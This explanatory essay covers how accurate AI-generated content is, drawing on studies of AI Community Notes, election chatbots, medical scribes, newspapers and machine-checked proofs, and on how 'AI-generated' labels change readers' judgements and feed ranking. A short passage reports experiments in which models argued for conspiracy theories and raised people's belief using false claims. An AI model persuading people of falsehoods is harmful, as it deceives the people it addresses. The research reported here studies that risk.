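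The number of falsehoods may also be a poor guide to the damage they do, because a count can mix serious cases with trivial ones. Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 46 of them (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to consequences such as unrest, fraud or harm to health, while the other 66 had little or none. The sample wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and it contained no human-made falsehoods, so it can't show whether AI-made or human-made misinformation is more dangerous.

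These proportions could change quickly. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 3% of people said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). As fakes improve, more people may use them and fact-checkers may miss more of them, so the measured share could stay flat while the true share rises. A better study would draw posts at random from a single feed and check each one's origin and accuracy. This would measure the rate directly and include accurate AI-assisted posts, which fact-checkers have no reason to examine.

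## How accurate is content made with AI?

The accuracy of AI-made content varies so much between tasks that no single error rate describes it. In October 2026, about one in seven chatbot answers to practical questions about voting was wrong or outdated. On X, volunteers rated AI-written corrections slightly more helpful than human ones. A computer-checked proof is equally sound whether a person or an AI wrote it. Much of the variation comes from the sources a model uses, whether it is allowed to decline to answer, and what happens to its output before anyone relies on it.

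### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, the user-rated corrections under misleading posts. AI notes carry a label, so raters can see that an AI wrote them.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. One model searched the web and X for evidence. A second decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The second model skipped 29% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7% because there was too little evidence.

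AI notes scored higher than human notes after Li and Bakker corrected for the AI writers' later start, although X displayed only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Li and Bakker first modelled the 108,169 individual ratings on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and found that politically centrist raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which gave AI notes 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The gap is small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54%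 of the rest.

Raters who had reservations about a note tagged it as incorrect about equally often for AI notes (24%) and human ones (23%). The AI notes did better on tone and sources. They cited Reuters about five times as often as human notes did, while people most often cited X itself. The AI notes' typical fault was correcting posts that didn't need it, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Raters with reservations tagged 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of human ones.

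*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all 31,464 AI notes from the first seven months. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, but among those that did, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. This comparison doesn't control for which posts the notes were about, and people write many notes about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers largely ignore. Success rates also varied widely among AI writers. The seven most prolific accounts all had rates above 86%, while two others had rates of 32% and 46%, well below the human average.

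X now runs its own AI writer. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that X displayed, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes and describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In the largest stream of posts it monitors, the writer submitted notes for only 12% of the posts for which it had drafted one. One filter on the drafts compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that someone took a picture out of context, the source has to contain exactly the same picture. This check would catch the recycled flood photograph in post B. After submission, another program tracks the early ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail.

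People still decide which notes appear, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Indicator objects that a project meant to involve the public now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose programs determine which languages and topics get attention. A flaw in one prolific program could also affect thousands of notes at once, many more than a volunteer's mistakes would.

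These studies lack an independent check of whether the AI notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite one such check, but it covers notes written before X allowed AI writers. In it, Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) judged 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a professional fact-checker assess 128 claims made by GPT-4 Turbo, of which 127 were rated true and one misleading. The claims came from a study in which 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with the model, which tried to refute it with evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

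Well-known conspiracy theories are an easier test for a model, because people have been publishing rebuttals for years. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a harder test, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants. Those who discussed their theory with a model came to believe it less than those who read a fact sheet or talked to a model about something else. Some analyses, but not all, also found lower belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

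The conversation itself may matter less than the information it conveys. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants' belief in their theories started at an average of about 81 out of 100. A full dialogue lowered it by about 12.5 points compared with a control group, and a single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by about 10.

But a change of mind doesn't prove that the argument was accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies of people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and found that models could raise belief as well as lower it. Afterwards they told participants if the model had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims. A model wrote the persuasive text in both conditions,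 so the difference between the honest and dishonest cases was the instruction a person had given it.

### Answers about news and voting

A chatbot that answers the public has a harder task than a note writer because people can ask it anything and nobody reviews its answers before users read them.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to test AI assistants on questions about the news. The broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20%, and serious sourcing faults in 31%. The sourcing faults largely explain why Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

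The company Forum AI later asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). We can't tell from this figure whether chatbots have become worse, because Forum AI used different questions and a different standard of judgement.

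A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search features with real voters' questions about the American midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that in October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered equally many questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the website and found them similar.

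States United's *AI and Elections* explains that voting rules are difficult because they vary by state, county and even precinct, and change with every election. In one example from the NPR report, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. But in States United's tests, factual errors fell from 7–8% to zero during 2026, though answers were still incomplete.

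Some errors begin on the websites that chatbots read. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. Wrong information often came from cited websites that themselves appeared to be partly AI-made. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for trusted organisations to supply election information, but this did not prevent significant errors. An unreviewed AI site can therefore do damage even if few people visit it, because a chatbot may repeat its mistakes with a citation that makes them look supported.

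### Citations, quotations and transcripts

Models also invent sources. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), nearly a quarter of 87 comments about hallucinations mentioned citations that were wrong or did not exist. These comments are anecdotes, so they can't establish an error rate. The Next Web describes a test in which researchers gave eight AI search tools 200 news articles and asked each tool to identify them and credit their publishers. Across 1,600 queries, the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, though Perplexity, the best of them, was wrong on 37%. Those products are now well over a year old. Readers can check a citation by opening it, so an invented one is easier to expose than an unsourced claim.

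Giving a model the right documents helps, but the model can still add things they don't contain. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about supplied documents. Hallucinations appeared in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, a Google tool designed to work from a user's own files, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. Several contained fabricated quotations. The ranking is uncertain because the test covered only 40 answers.

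A larger study looked at AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft notes for a clinician to sign. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial products on the same 142 consultations. AI systems first proposed 13,678 possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. After the less important ones were filtered out, two models from different families tried to refute each remaining candidate, and 618 survived. About a third of the notes contained at least one of these verified errors. The share falls to about 25% when the count excludes invented identities and dates, because a patient's record would have supplied the correct ones.

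Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the same notes contained a failure, depending on how strictly failures were counted. The voting, news and scribe studies also used different standards from one another, so their percentages don't reliably show which tasks are harder.

### Newspaper articles

The best evidence that human work is more accurate comes from a study of American newspapers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as mixed. The team found hallucinated claims in 41% of the AI-generated articles they checked. This was 8.2 times the rate for human-written articles, which implies a human rate of about 5%.

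These rates support the statistical claim behind many origin rules, at least for newspapers in 2025, but they also show that such a rule might achieve little. If the rates held for the whole collection, 1,000 articles would include 52 AI-generated ones, 21 of them with hallucinated claims, and 909 human-written ones, about 45 of them with such claims. Leaving aside the mixed articles, demoting everything AI-generated would push down about a third of the articles with hallucinated claims, along with 31 articles without any.

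The difference between 41% and 5% may also partly reflect which newspapers use AI. Papers with a circulation below 100,000 had AI text in 9.3% of their articles, compared with 1.7% at larger ones, and small papers may have fewer editors to check articles. A fair test of AI assistance would compare similar assignments done by the same reporters and editors with and without AI. This study relied on a detector to identify AI use, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

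The 41% figure comes from published articles, so any review they went through had failed to remove the errors. Only 7 of 200 AI-flagged articles that the team read closely disclosed any use of AI. An editor who doesn't know that a model wrote a draft has less reason to look for the mistakes that models make, such as invented quotations.

### Proofs that a machine checks

In formal mathematics, reliability does not depend on trusting the author at all. A proof assistant such as Lean is a language in which people or models write proofs that a computer can check. The process has three parts:

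1. Someone states the claim in the formal language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof as a series of steps.
3. A small program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted.

The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucination doesn't matter when a model writes proofs for a proof checker, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker has no information about who wrote the proof and doesn't need any.

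Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that no reader could realistically check line by line. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who wants to rely on the result needs to trust the proof checker and confirm that the short final statement matches Fermat's claim that, for n > 2, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

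Software is harder to describe. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and states the goal as:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition, and the checker would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Kleppmann expects deciding what to prove to become the main difficulty as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

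Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take years. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. One of the new proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors. It establishes that no input up to a set size can crash them with a memory error, provided they run as a single thread. The proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or whether the library does what its users want.

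### What predicts accuracy

The table compares five tasks by what the model had to work from and what checked the result.

| Task | Material | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Searches of the web and X | Automatic filters, then raters | "Incorrect" tags about as common as for human notes |
| Voting answers | The model's training and web pages of mixed quality | None before the user reads the answer | 14% wrong or outdated |
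| Clinical notes | The consultation itself | A clinician, after the audited draft | Failures in about a third of drafts |
| AI-generated newspaper articles | Unknown | Varies by newspaper | Hallucinated claims in 41% |
| Formal proofs | A precise statement | Proof checker | Invalid proofs rejected |

Reliable, current sources help make AI content accurate, but the model has to stick to them. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes had a clear advantage on health and medicine, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content, where their program lacked the necessary tools. Human writers also depend on their sources. A reporter who copies an old registration deadline from a poorly maintained website will be as wrong as a chatbot that does the same.

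Checking helps most when the task has a clear standard and the checker is competent to apply it. Every step of a proof has such a standard. A news summary has one for its quotations and dates, but its fairness is a matter of judgement. Accuracy also depends on whether the system can decline to answer. X's AI writer can discard nine drafts and submit the tenth, while a chatbot that answers every voter must also be right about obscure counties.

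There is the least evidence for having a named person answer for errors. None of these studies randomly assigned some work to a responsible person and some to nobody. The practice could plausibly improve accuracy, because someone who will take the blame has a reason to check, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Clinicians sign AI-drafted notes, for example, and a hurried one could sign a note that contains an error.

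These conditions apply to people as well as models, but origin still matters in some cases. In 2025, AI origin was a useful warning about a newspaper article if the reader knew nothing else about it. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, knowing its origin adds nothing to the evidence that it is correct. Most content falls between these two cases.

### The safety guide and the dam video

Post C, the flood safety guide that a model drafted and a local official checked, meets most of the conditions. Its general advice, such as keeping out of moving water, appears in many reliable sources, so a current model is likely to get it right. The shelter address and the list of closed roads are riskier because, like the voting rules that chatbots got wrong, they differ from place to place and change quickly. The official should spend most of her time checking these details, which she is well placed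 to do because she knows the town. If she signs the guide without reading it, residents may trust it more than they should. Even a carefully checked guide can be out of date an hour later if the river closes another road, as could a guide she had written herself.

If a neighbour wrote a rival guide from memory, without AI, it would have no current sources and no review, and an out-of-date evacuation route in it would be just as dangerous.

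Post D, the AI-generated video of a dam collapse, fails every condition. It is not based on any real event, nobody with knowledge of the dam reviewed it, and its maker takes no responsibility for it. The video is false because it presents an invented event as real, and it would be just as false if someone had staged the collapse with a scale model. If the water authority's engineers instead calculated how a breach would flood the valley, had an AI model animate their figures, and published the result as a simulation, the video could be entirely AI-generated and still give residents an accurate picture of the risk.

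## Do readers take an AI label as a verdict on accuracy?

To some extent they do. In most experiments, people rate items labelled "AI-generated" as somewhat less accurate, even when the items are true. The drop is usually small, and it often doesn't extend to what people would share or which policies they support. But the label would be equally correct on the fake dam-collapse video (post D) and on the engineers' animated simulation of a breach, so it can't help anyone decide which to believe.

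### A policy article and sixteen headlines

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. The participants came from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels that most such experiments use. About half saw an "AI" icon and a note at the end of the article stating that ChatGPT had generated the article.

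The note lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by about 3% of its range. Support for the policy and concern about online misinformation did not measurably change.

Some of the penalty may come from unfamiliarity. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the note's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among them. When the survey ran in mid-2024, just over half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, so the same note might have less effect today. The experiment also covered only one policy, and some people may have been reacting to ChatGPT in particular.

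Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested whether labels help people separate true items from false ones, which an experiment with a single article can't show. Their 2023 experiment involved 1,976 Americans and 16 news stories, half of them true. Each story had two headlines, the original and one ChatGPT wrote from the article. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they would be to share it.

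Labelling the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy rating by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the combined effect on accuracy and sharing was similar for true and false stories. Altay and Gilardi found a similar drop when they mislabelled human-written headlines as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated the ChatGPT headlines slightly more accurate than the originals.

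People did not treat "AI-generated" as a synonym for "false", however. A label that called a headline false had more than three times the effect. A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, looked for the cause of the smaller penalty by giving some participants a definition of "AI-generated":

- When the definition was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the penalty was about the same as with no definition.
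- When it was that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and AI had written a first draft, there was no significant penalty.
- When it was that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, there was no significant penalty either.

People who see the bare label therefore seem to assume that nobody supervised the work. They would be right about most slop but wrong about the flood safety guide (post C), which a model drafted and a local official checked.

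### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* distinguishes two purposes for labels. A process label, such as "AI-generated", tells viewers how an item was made or edited. A harm label warns that an item may mislead, however it was made. The old flood photograph presented as today's (post B) would fit a harm label, but an AI label on it would be incorrect.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary.

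In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD. A label describing the image as manipulated lowered it by 0.27 SD, and one headed "False" lowered it by 0.23 SD, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant. The second experiment separately varied whether the label said the image was AI-generated and whether it said the image could mislead people. A hybrid label with both statements lowered belief by 0.34 SD, and neither statement made the other more effective.

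The labels had less effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment on it in either experiment. In the first experiment, the other three labels all made people less willing to say they would share or like it.

Participants found that the AI label explained how the image was made better than the "False" label did. On average, they reported that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that gave no information about truth. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so relying on the labels this way did no harm, but Wittenberg and colleagues could not test what happens when a process label appears on accurate content.

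A harm label takes longer to apply than a process label, because someone has to assess the claim first. A platform can attach a process label as soon as it finds a watermark in the file. Before it could put a harm label on post B, someone would have to find the older copy of the photograph, and by then many residents may have seen the post.

### Errors on true posts and old photographs

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union the same 24 posts in April 2025. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI-generated images, and a third saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

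These combinations match the four flood posts, although post C is mainly text and the experiment tested only images.

| Image | Claim | Nearest flood post | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | True | A, the eyewitness photograph | No clear change |
| Human-made | False | B, the recycled photograph | Fewer |
| AI-generated | True | C, the checked guide | Fewer |
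| AI-generated | False | D, the invented dam collapse | More |

People rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. In the regression results, the two side effects were roughly as large as this benefit. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, doubting labeled content and trusting unlabeled content.

To measure the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity, a standard measure of the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart:

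d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and someone who accepted 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones would score about 0.5. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that many supporters of labels expect.

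Höltervennhoff and colleagues found too few true posts with realistic AI images, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts to make them true. Readers may also become less suspicious of posts with AI images as AI illustrations become more common.

People who saw partly incorrect labels still relied on them, and they were more likely to believe a false claim when its AI-generated image had no label. In the small laboratory study *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. The measured brain responses were the same for both kinds of face but changed with the label. If viewers can't see the difference, they have little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

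### The implied truth effect

The greater trust in human-made falsehoods resembles an older finding about fact-checks. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that warnings on some false headlines can make headlines without warnings seem more accurate, because readers suspect that someone has checked them and found nothing wrong.

This inference can be rational. Let c be the chance that a fact-checker has examined a headline and e the chance that the fact-checker gets it wrong. In a simplified version of their model:

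odds that an untagged headline is true = prior odds × (1 − c × e) ÷ (1 − c × (1 − e))

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true, thinks fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines, and expects them to make mistakes 5% of the time. A true headline then has a 98% chance of carrying no warning, and a false one has a 62% chance. Seeing no warning therefore multiplies the odds that the headline is true by 0.98 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6, which raises the reader's estimate to 61%. If fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they examine, an untagged headline is one that nobody has checked. True and false headlines then have the same 60% chance of being untagged, so a missing tag no longer changes the reader's estimate.

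Pennycook and colleagues tested both predictions. In their first experiment, with 5,271 Americans, half of the false headlines carried a small "disputed" notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy of the tagged headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.187, while the perceived accuracy of the untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. In the second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Three-quarters of the false headlines had "FALSE" stamped on them in red, and participants knew that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or true.

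| False headlines in the second experiment | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No warnings in use | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others carried the stamp | 36.2% |

When most of the true headlines were also stamped "TRUE", people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps.

For AI labels to make unlabelled items seem more accurate, readers have to infer that an unlabelled item is human-made and that a human-made item is more likely to be true. The evidence that people make both inferences is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this pattern with images. Altay and Gilardi found no effect on unlabelled headlines, even after telling participants that every AI-generated headline would have a label. *It Works When It Works* found limited evidence for the first inference in two experiments on political images. The effect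 may be stronger for pictures, which people often treat as evidence that something happened.

Incomplete labelling, one of the conditions for the effect, is already normal. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads with standard provenance signals. The platforms had labelled only 33% of a sample of deepfakes identified by experts.

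Marking human-made content too, as Mitrevska and colleagues suggest, would make origin less ambiguous. But unlike the "TRUE" stamp, which appeared only on headlines that someone had found to be true, such a mark would not indicate accuracy. A "captured with a camera" notice, like the one YouTube displays for some videos with Content Credentials, would be correct on post B and might make residents more likely to believe it.

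### Null and contrary results

Several experiments found no penalty from AI labels on the outcomes they measured. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think an image was less human-made, whether or not this was true, but did not change how truthful they thought it was or whether they said they would engage with it. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that the design affected how much people trusted the label, but labels had no effect on engagement.

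*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make messages about public policy less persuasive. This fits the British survey, in which the note made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy, possibly because people can doubt a source and still find its argument convincing.

According to The Debrief, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that an AI label could make false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. The result for false posts conflicts with most other findings, but the result for correct posts agrees with Höltervennhoff and colleagues that labels can make people doubt something true.

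Readers may also penalise the person who uses AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, even when disclosure was compulsory. The local official could lose some of her readers' trust by honestly labelling a guide she had checked line by line.

### Showing readers the evidence

If readers use an AI label to judge accuracy because they have nothing better, a platform could give them something better. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, propose a "provenance density" indicator, a panel beside a text that shows how many of its claims have support and from which sources. A well-supported text might show "5/5" claims verified. ("Provenance" here means the evidence behind the claims, rather than the origin of the file.)

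They tested the idea on 81 people, who each read three short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate, while others contained convincing made-up details, such as a fictional Chinese dynasty. Each participant saw one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the density panel. They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

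| Display | True texts | Invented texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Density panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The gap between true and invented texts was two and a half times as large with the panel as with the banner. However, Zhang and colleagues set the panel by hand to show strong support for true texts and none for invented ones, so it was always right. The result is therefore an upper limit on how well the display could work.

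The topics also differed between conditions. For example, the only true text that people read without a label was about quantum computing, while the true texts with a banner were about silk and matcha. This makes it hard to interpret the higher rating of true texts with the banner, which is the opposite of the penalty that Altay and Gilardi found.

A working version would have to calculate the score automatically. The proposed method splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives every source it finds a weight:

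w = reputation of the site × (share of the claim's keywords that match)³

It then combines the weights:

D = (1 − I) × tanh[(1/5) × Σ over claims (Σ over sources w)^1.2]

The variable I measures how often five answers that a model generates to the same question contradict one another. The tanh function keeps the score, D, below 1. If a text makes five claims, each supported by one government page that matches all the claim's keywords, and the five answers agree, D is tanh(1), or about 0.76. If each page matched only half the keywords, D would be about 0.08.

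The formula adds up support but subtracts nothing for unsupported claims. A text with five well-supported claims and one invented claim could therefore score as high as a text with only the five well-supported claims.

Zhang and colleagues tested the automatic score on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which contained hallucinations. The score correctly ranked a random pair of one sound and one hallucinated answer about 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The count of supporting evidence did no better than chance on its own, partly because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions reached 60%. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a system built today might do much better, but it would still need accurate sources.

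New information would remain a problem even for a good system. In the first hour of the flood, the eyewitness photograph (post A) might be the only evidence that the high street was under water. An indicator that counts supporting sources would rate it poorly until other people posted pictures or a newspaper confirmed it.

### The right to know

Supporters of labels can reply that readers are entitled to know how content was made, whatever they conclude from it. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. People may care about origin for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as supporting human illustrators or knowing whether a personal story happened to anyone. Hiding a true fact because readers might draw the wrong conclusion from it would also be paternalistic.

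The experiments don't refute this argument, but they suggest that a label should be more informative. "AI-generated" leads people to imagine that no human supervised the process, so applying it to post C would mislead residents about how the guide was produced. "Drafted with AI, checked by the town's emergency officer" would better respect their right to know.

Altay and Gilardi's results on definitions suggest that such wording could remove much of the penalty. Altay and Gilardi also cite a study by Toff and Simon in which labelled news articles lost much less trust when readers could see a list of the AI's sources. However, *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which detailed disclosures led people to check sources more often but reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though participants had asked for the detail.

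Like the legal duties to label, a right to know doesn't require a platform to rank labelled content lower.

### How the penalty reaches the ranking

An AI label can affect ranking even if the platform has no rule that ranks posts by origin. If the label makes people less likely to open, like or share a post, the platform's model learns to predict less engagement for similar posts, including some that nobody has seen yet, and ranks them lower.

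A ranking rule that penalizes AI origin would add a second penalty to the one from the label, and neither depends on whether the post is true. In an invented example, a post would score 0.80 without a label, and the label reduces every positive reaction by 5%, so the score falls to 0.76. If the platform also halves the scores of AI-generated posts, the score falls to 0.38.

The size of the first penalty in a real feed is unknown. Most of the experiments found little or no change in what people said they would do, and none measured behaviour on a live platform. Viewers scrolling quickly may not notice a label, as some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants did not. But a feed adds up millions of decisions, so an effect too small to detect in a survey could still move posts down.

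The loss could also spread to an author's other work. If the official honestly labels her AI-drafted guides and they get fewer clicks, the model may start to predict less interest in everything she posts, including a warning she writes herself. An author who conceals AI use would avoid this.

Where the law allows it, a platform could measure the effect of AI labels by hiding them from a small random group of viewers and comparing that group's behaviour with everyone else's. It could then correct its predictions for the difference. Without such a test, engineers who see that AI-labelled posts get less engagement can't tell whether viewers disliked the posts or were put off by the label.

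## When is human origin a good reason to rank something higher?

Human origin is a good reason to rank something higher when it is part of what a post claims or what readers value, as in eyewitness testimony or art. It can also help when a platform can't afford better evidence of accuracy. Supporters of origin rules also argue from the volume of AI content, creators' income, the training of future models and bias in search software. Several of these arguments would hold even if AI-made posts were as accurate as human ones.

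### Origin as evidence of accuracy

If human-made posts are more often accurate, favouring them should make a feed more accurate. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 posts about a flood and room to recommend 600. Some of the posts are "backed", meaning they cite a source anyone can check.

| | Backed | Not backed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 450 posts, 405 accurate (90%) | 150 posts, 75 accurate (50%) | 600 posts, 480 accurate (80%) |
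| AI-made | 200 posts, 180 accurate (90%) | 200 posts, 100 accurate (50%) | 400 posts, 280 accurate (70%) |

Choosing 600 posts at random would yield 456 accurate ones on average. Choosing the 600 human-made posts yields 480, so the origin rule helps. But choosing 600 of the 650 backed posts, whoever made them, yields 540 on average. Human-made posts are more accurate overall only because a larger share of them are backed. Among backed posts, both groups are 90% accurate, so a platform that knows which posts are backed gains nothing by also considering origin.

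Origin is still somewhat useful if it predicts accuracy among backed posts, perhaps because models misread their sources more often than people do. Suppose 94% of the backed human posts and 81% of the backed AI posts were accurate, so that the average for all backed posts was still 90%. The platform should take all 450 backed human posts and fill the other 150 places with backed AI posts, which would give about 545 accurate posts instead of 540. The gain is small because nearly all the backed posts get a place either way. If the platform had room for only 400 posts, using origin would raise the number of accurate ones from 360 to 376.

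Checking a post's backing may also take a lot of work, since someone has to open the source and compare it with the post. Take the original figures again, but let the platform check only 200 posts. If it ignores origin and checks 200 at random, it will typically find 130 backed posts, reject 70 and fill the other 470 places with unchecked posts, for about 474 accurate posts. Selecting by origin alone would give it 480 without any checking. It can reach 490 by combining the two methods, starting with the human-made posts, checking 200 AI-made ones, and swapping the 100 backed posts it finds for 100 unchecked human-made ones.

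This supports origin rules, because no large feed can check every source. But the argument holds only if the platform can easily and correctly identify each post's origin, which it often can't do for text that people and models wrote together.

### Cheap content in bulk

Making a post used to take effort, so the fact that a detailed guide existed was weak evidence that someone thought the subject worth a day's work. AI removes much of that evidence. A producer who cares only about money will publish an item when:

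expected views × income per view > cost of making the item

If each view earns a tenth of a cent and a typical post gets 50 views, a post earns 5 cents. Few people would spend an hour writing for that, but someone with a program that makes posts for a hundredth of a cent each could profit from making millions. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an estimate that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

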